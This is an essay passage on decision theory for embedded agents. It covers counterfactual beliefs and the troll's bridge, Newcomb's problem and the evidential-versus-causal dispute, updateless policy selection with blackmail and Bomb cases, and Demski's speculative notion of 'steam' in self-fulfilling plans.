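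### Counterfactuals as separate beliefs

If neither proof nor conditional probability compares actions correctly, an agent might have beliefs about the consequences of each action that it derives from neither. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski compares this to probability theory, which mostly lets people believe anything as long as their probabilities are consistent with each other. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals could allow an agent almost any beliefs about the actions it doesn't take, provided that its beliefs about the action it does take agree with what happens.

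Such an agent can cross the troll's bridge. Even if it proved that crossing was bad, it could still believe that crossing would be good, so the step from "provably bad" to "doesn't cross" fails, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied. The agent also doesn't need forced exploration. It experiments when it thinks the information is worth the risk, and can avoid pressing the button that destroys the world.

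But Demski thinks this is too permissive. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and is certain to lose money on. Roughly, the agent puts two prices on the same thing, and the bookmaker trades at both. To avoid this, the agent would have to return to conditional expectations, which led it to refuse to cross the bridge.

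He avoids the problem by letting the two expectations agree in fact without defining them to be equal. Suppose the agent expects +10 from crossing on both measures. The Löbian argument depends on what the agent would do if crossing were provably bad. In that case the conditional expectation would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at +10, so the agent would cross. The proof therefore fails, the case never arises, and the two expectations never actually differ.

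This repair lacks an account of how an agent should come to have such beliefs. Demski wanted rules under which counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones as the agent learns, but acknowledged that he hadn't constructed any. His proposals also don't cover problems in which an agent would do better to ignore what it has observed.

### Newcomb's problem

Garrabrant's predictor is similar to the one in Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have argued about since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

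| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory scores an action by conditional expectation:

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

It recommends one box, and would do so with any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The opaque box is already full or empty. If it is full with probability p, then

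one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

so taking both is better by $1,000 for every value of p. Each theory fills in the missing function, and they fill it in differently.

The case for the causal theory is that an agent shouldn't pay for good news it can't bring about. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an evidential agent does. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a message asking for $100 million in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Given the message, paying means that there is no scandal, so the evidential agent pays. It loses an average of

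0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million

Paying does not prevent a scandal. An agent that refuses to pay hears from the researcher only when there is a scandal, and loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million on average.

The argument for taking one box is that people who do so usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually don't. The same conflict arises without a predictor in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting always gives 1 more if the twin's choice is held fixed, so the causal theory recommends it. But the twins can't choose differently, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. Cooperators still do better when the match is imperfect. Against an opponent that makes the same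 choice 90% of the time, they average 1.8 and defectors average 1.2.

Causal decision theory's advice also depends on when the agent decides. Before the agent is copied, the theory recommends rewriting the agent's code so that both copies will cooperate. After the copying, it recommends leaving the code unchanged, because each copy now treats the other's choice as independent of its own. The agent's goals are the same at both times, but many decision theorists still consider defection rational once the copies exist.

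The two theories disagree less often than these examples suggest. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) argues that an evidential agent can sometimes break the link between its action and the state of the world by examining its own beliefs and desires as it deliberates. It then makes the choice that the causal theory recommends.

Selection normally assumes that an option's score doesn't depend on the process that chose it. In annealing, for example, a set of weights has the same score whichever program tests it. Newcomb's problem undermines this assumption. Taking one box earns a million dollars if the predictor expected it, but nothing if the agent habitually takes both boxes and took one on a whim that the predictor didn't foresee. In 2019, Demski noted that somebody could upset a search by giving it an objective that depends on its own choices, but he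 set such cases aside as uninteresting for his purposes. I think they matter more than that, because an embedded agent may meet other agents that can read its code.

Some learning methods have the assumption built in. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn a value for each action. When rewards depend on the agent's policy, such agents can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best to an agent following it. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem isn't ratifiable, because an agent that reliably does so finds the million there and would then get another $1,000 by taking both.

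### Choosing a policy in advance

One response is to score whole policies, before the agent observes anything, instead of individual actions. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with another blackmail case. A researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. He can predict what the agent will do, and he releases the virus only if he is sure that it will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a causal agent pays, and the researcher targets it because he predicts this. An agent that compares policies sees that "pay if threatened" costs $100 million and "refuse if threatened" costs nothing, because the researcher won't release the virus if he expects a refusal.

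This is the idea behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The agent does whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. It still performs a selection, but does so before the researcher or the predictor has acted.

The method is also useful in cases without blackmail, such as a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, or 50 cents per game on average. If she never shows her card, p is always one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a low card therefore loses her 25 cents, but it keeps Bob from knowing when her card is high.

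Sometimes following the policy means losing far more than 25 cents. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* discusses a case called Bomb. You must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and Left is the better choice if it is empty. A predictor put a bomb in Left if it expected you to take Right on seeing the bomb, and you can see that the bomb is there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict you again. Functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory, recommends taking Left. Its defenders can say that agents with this policy almost never see a bomb, but you have already seen one, and taking Left will no longer help you avoid that. An agent that chooses policies has to accept a terrible result in a situation it considered almost impossible, even after it finds itself there.

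A policy also has to cover every situation in advance. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. The larger difficulty is that an embedded agent will meet situations it hasn't thought of, so its earlier self didn't know enough to make all the decisions. The agent also can't always return to its earlier state of knowledge. A Bayesian agent can set aside an observation and reason from its original probabilities. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no such starting point, so nobody knows how it should set aside a fact that it learned by calculation.

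Better prediction can even be a handicap. Suppose two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A person who has heard that her opponent is an updateless agent and a superb predictor writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then needs a function from policies to outcomes, and an embedded agent isn't given that either. Suppose the blackmailer copied the agent's code yesterday and bases his prediction on the copy. A causal agent that chooses a policy today still treats the copy's behaviour as fixed, so it still pays. To refuse, it has to think of its choice as the output of an algorithm that also determines what the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as the second main idea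 of updateless decision theory, and say that nobody has made it precise. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language. It would also have to know how its choice affects an opponent who copies it 80% of the time, or one who has only a rough idea of how it thinks.

### Plans that make themselves true

An agent's beliefs about its own actions can also help to cause them. Suppose an agent starts a long job only if it is at least 50% sure that it will finish, and it finishes 90% of the jobs it starts. If it forecasts a 90% chance of finishing, it starts, and the forecast is right. If it forecasts 0%, it doesn't start, and that forecast is right too. The agent therefore can't choose between the forecasts on accuracy alone. If it wants the job done, it should adopt the 90% forecast, which then serves as a plan as well as a prediction.

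In *Steam* (2022), an informal essay that grew out of a discussion with Sahil Kulshrestha, Demski proposed the name "steam" for what such a plan has. An idle idea has little steam, and a project that takes up all of somebody's attention is at full steam. He speculated that steam might be a third quantity in an agent's thinking, alongside probability and utility, and offered three ways to understand it.

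On the simplest account, steam is the agent's probability that it will do something. Each time you resist a biscuit, you get evidence that you are someone who resists biscuits, and the plan to resist them gains steam. Taking the $10 bill and crossing the troll's bridge are then good options that have no steam. This account describes both failures neatly but doesn't show how to fix them, because the agent reached its low probability by valid reasoning.

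Demski also suggested that steam might be the force that moves these probabilities. Quantilizers are proposed agents that start with a probability distribution over possible actions and may change it only by a limited amount. If no action may become more than ten times as likely, an action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 1 in 1,000. In Yudkowsky's terms, the agent can apply at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of optimisation. The limit protects the agent from actions that score well only because its measure of success is faulty.

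On the third reading, steam helps an agent's selves at different times coordinate. Demski imagines an agent that is good at puzzles but doesn't know it. It avoids puzzles, gives up on them early and would bet against itself, so for most purposes it is bad at puzzles. If it knows that it is good at them but doesn't know that it knows, it still expects its later self to give up, so it seldom starts. This goes further than the island swimmer's mistaken forecast, because the agent is right about its ability and wrong only about its confidence.

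Updateless decision theory originally ignored this sort of coordination, so an agent following the original version can get $5 instead of $10 in the earlier example with the red and green buttons. An agent following a later version chooses both presses together and gets the $10. Demski considers this unrealistic for an agent with limited computing power, and hopes that steam might describe what such agents do instead. His more formal mathematics for steam didn't capture all of this, and he warned that the connections were very speculative. One admiring reader couldn't say how steam differed from motivation.

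I think the essay's most useful contribution is the idea that an agent can choose its forecast of itself. But to choose between forecasts, the agent has to know what would happen under each one. An agent that has always forecast failure has never seen itself start a job, so it has no more evidence about what would happen if it forecast success than an agent that takes the $5 bill has about what would happen if it took the $10 bill.

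### The hole in the world

None of these problems looks hard from the outside. Anyone reading about the five-and-ten problem can see that the agent should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a reader has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. She can put different programs into the hole and compare the results. This gives her a function from programs to outcomes, which puts her in Alexei's position.

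The distinction between selection and control explains why a designer would build an agent that refuses blackmail, even though paying looks better to an agent that already faces the virus. The designer selects among programs before any of them acts, while the program she picks has to act once, from inside the world. The distinction also explains why a false belief about the $10 bill can last for ever, since a selection process would have tried taking the bill, and why testing the belief is dangerous when every trial has real consequences.

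Judging actions from a designer's position doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can agree that a designer should build agents that take one box, and still maintain that taking both is rational once the boxes are on the table. The dispute is over whether to judge rationality from the designer's position or from that of the agent making the choice. Determinism makes this dispute harder to avoid, because the past and the laws of nature together fix what an agent will do, and so match its action much as a perfect predictor's forecast would. Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory against an objection of this kind from Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga, and stresses the role of laws as predictors.

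The distinction between selection and control also does not determine what would follow from an action that a program is certain not to take. Calling the action counterfactual only names that difficulty. A controller's lack of trials is not the whole problem, because the logical inductor at the troll's bridge had crossed safely many times before it stopped. People can compare such actions, though it is unclear how. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and think that she would have to be blind to do it, but she still ranks the $5 lower. Nobody has yet explained how to write a program that can reason about itself as fully as these agents do and be as reliably sensible as people are.
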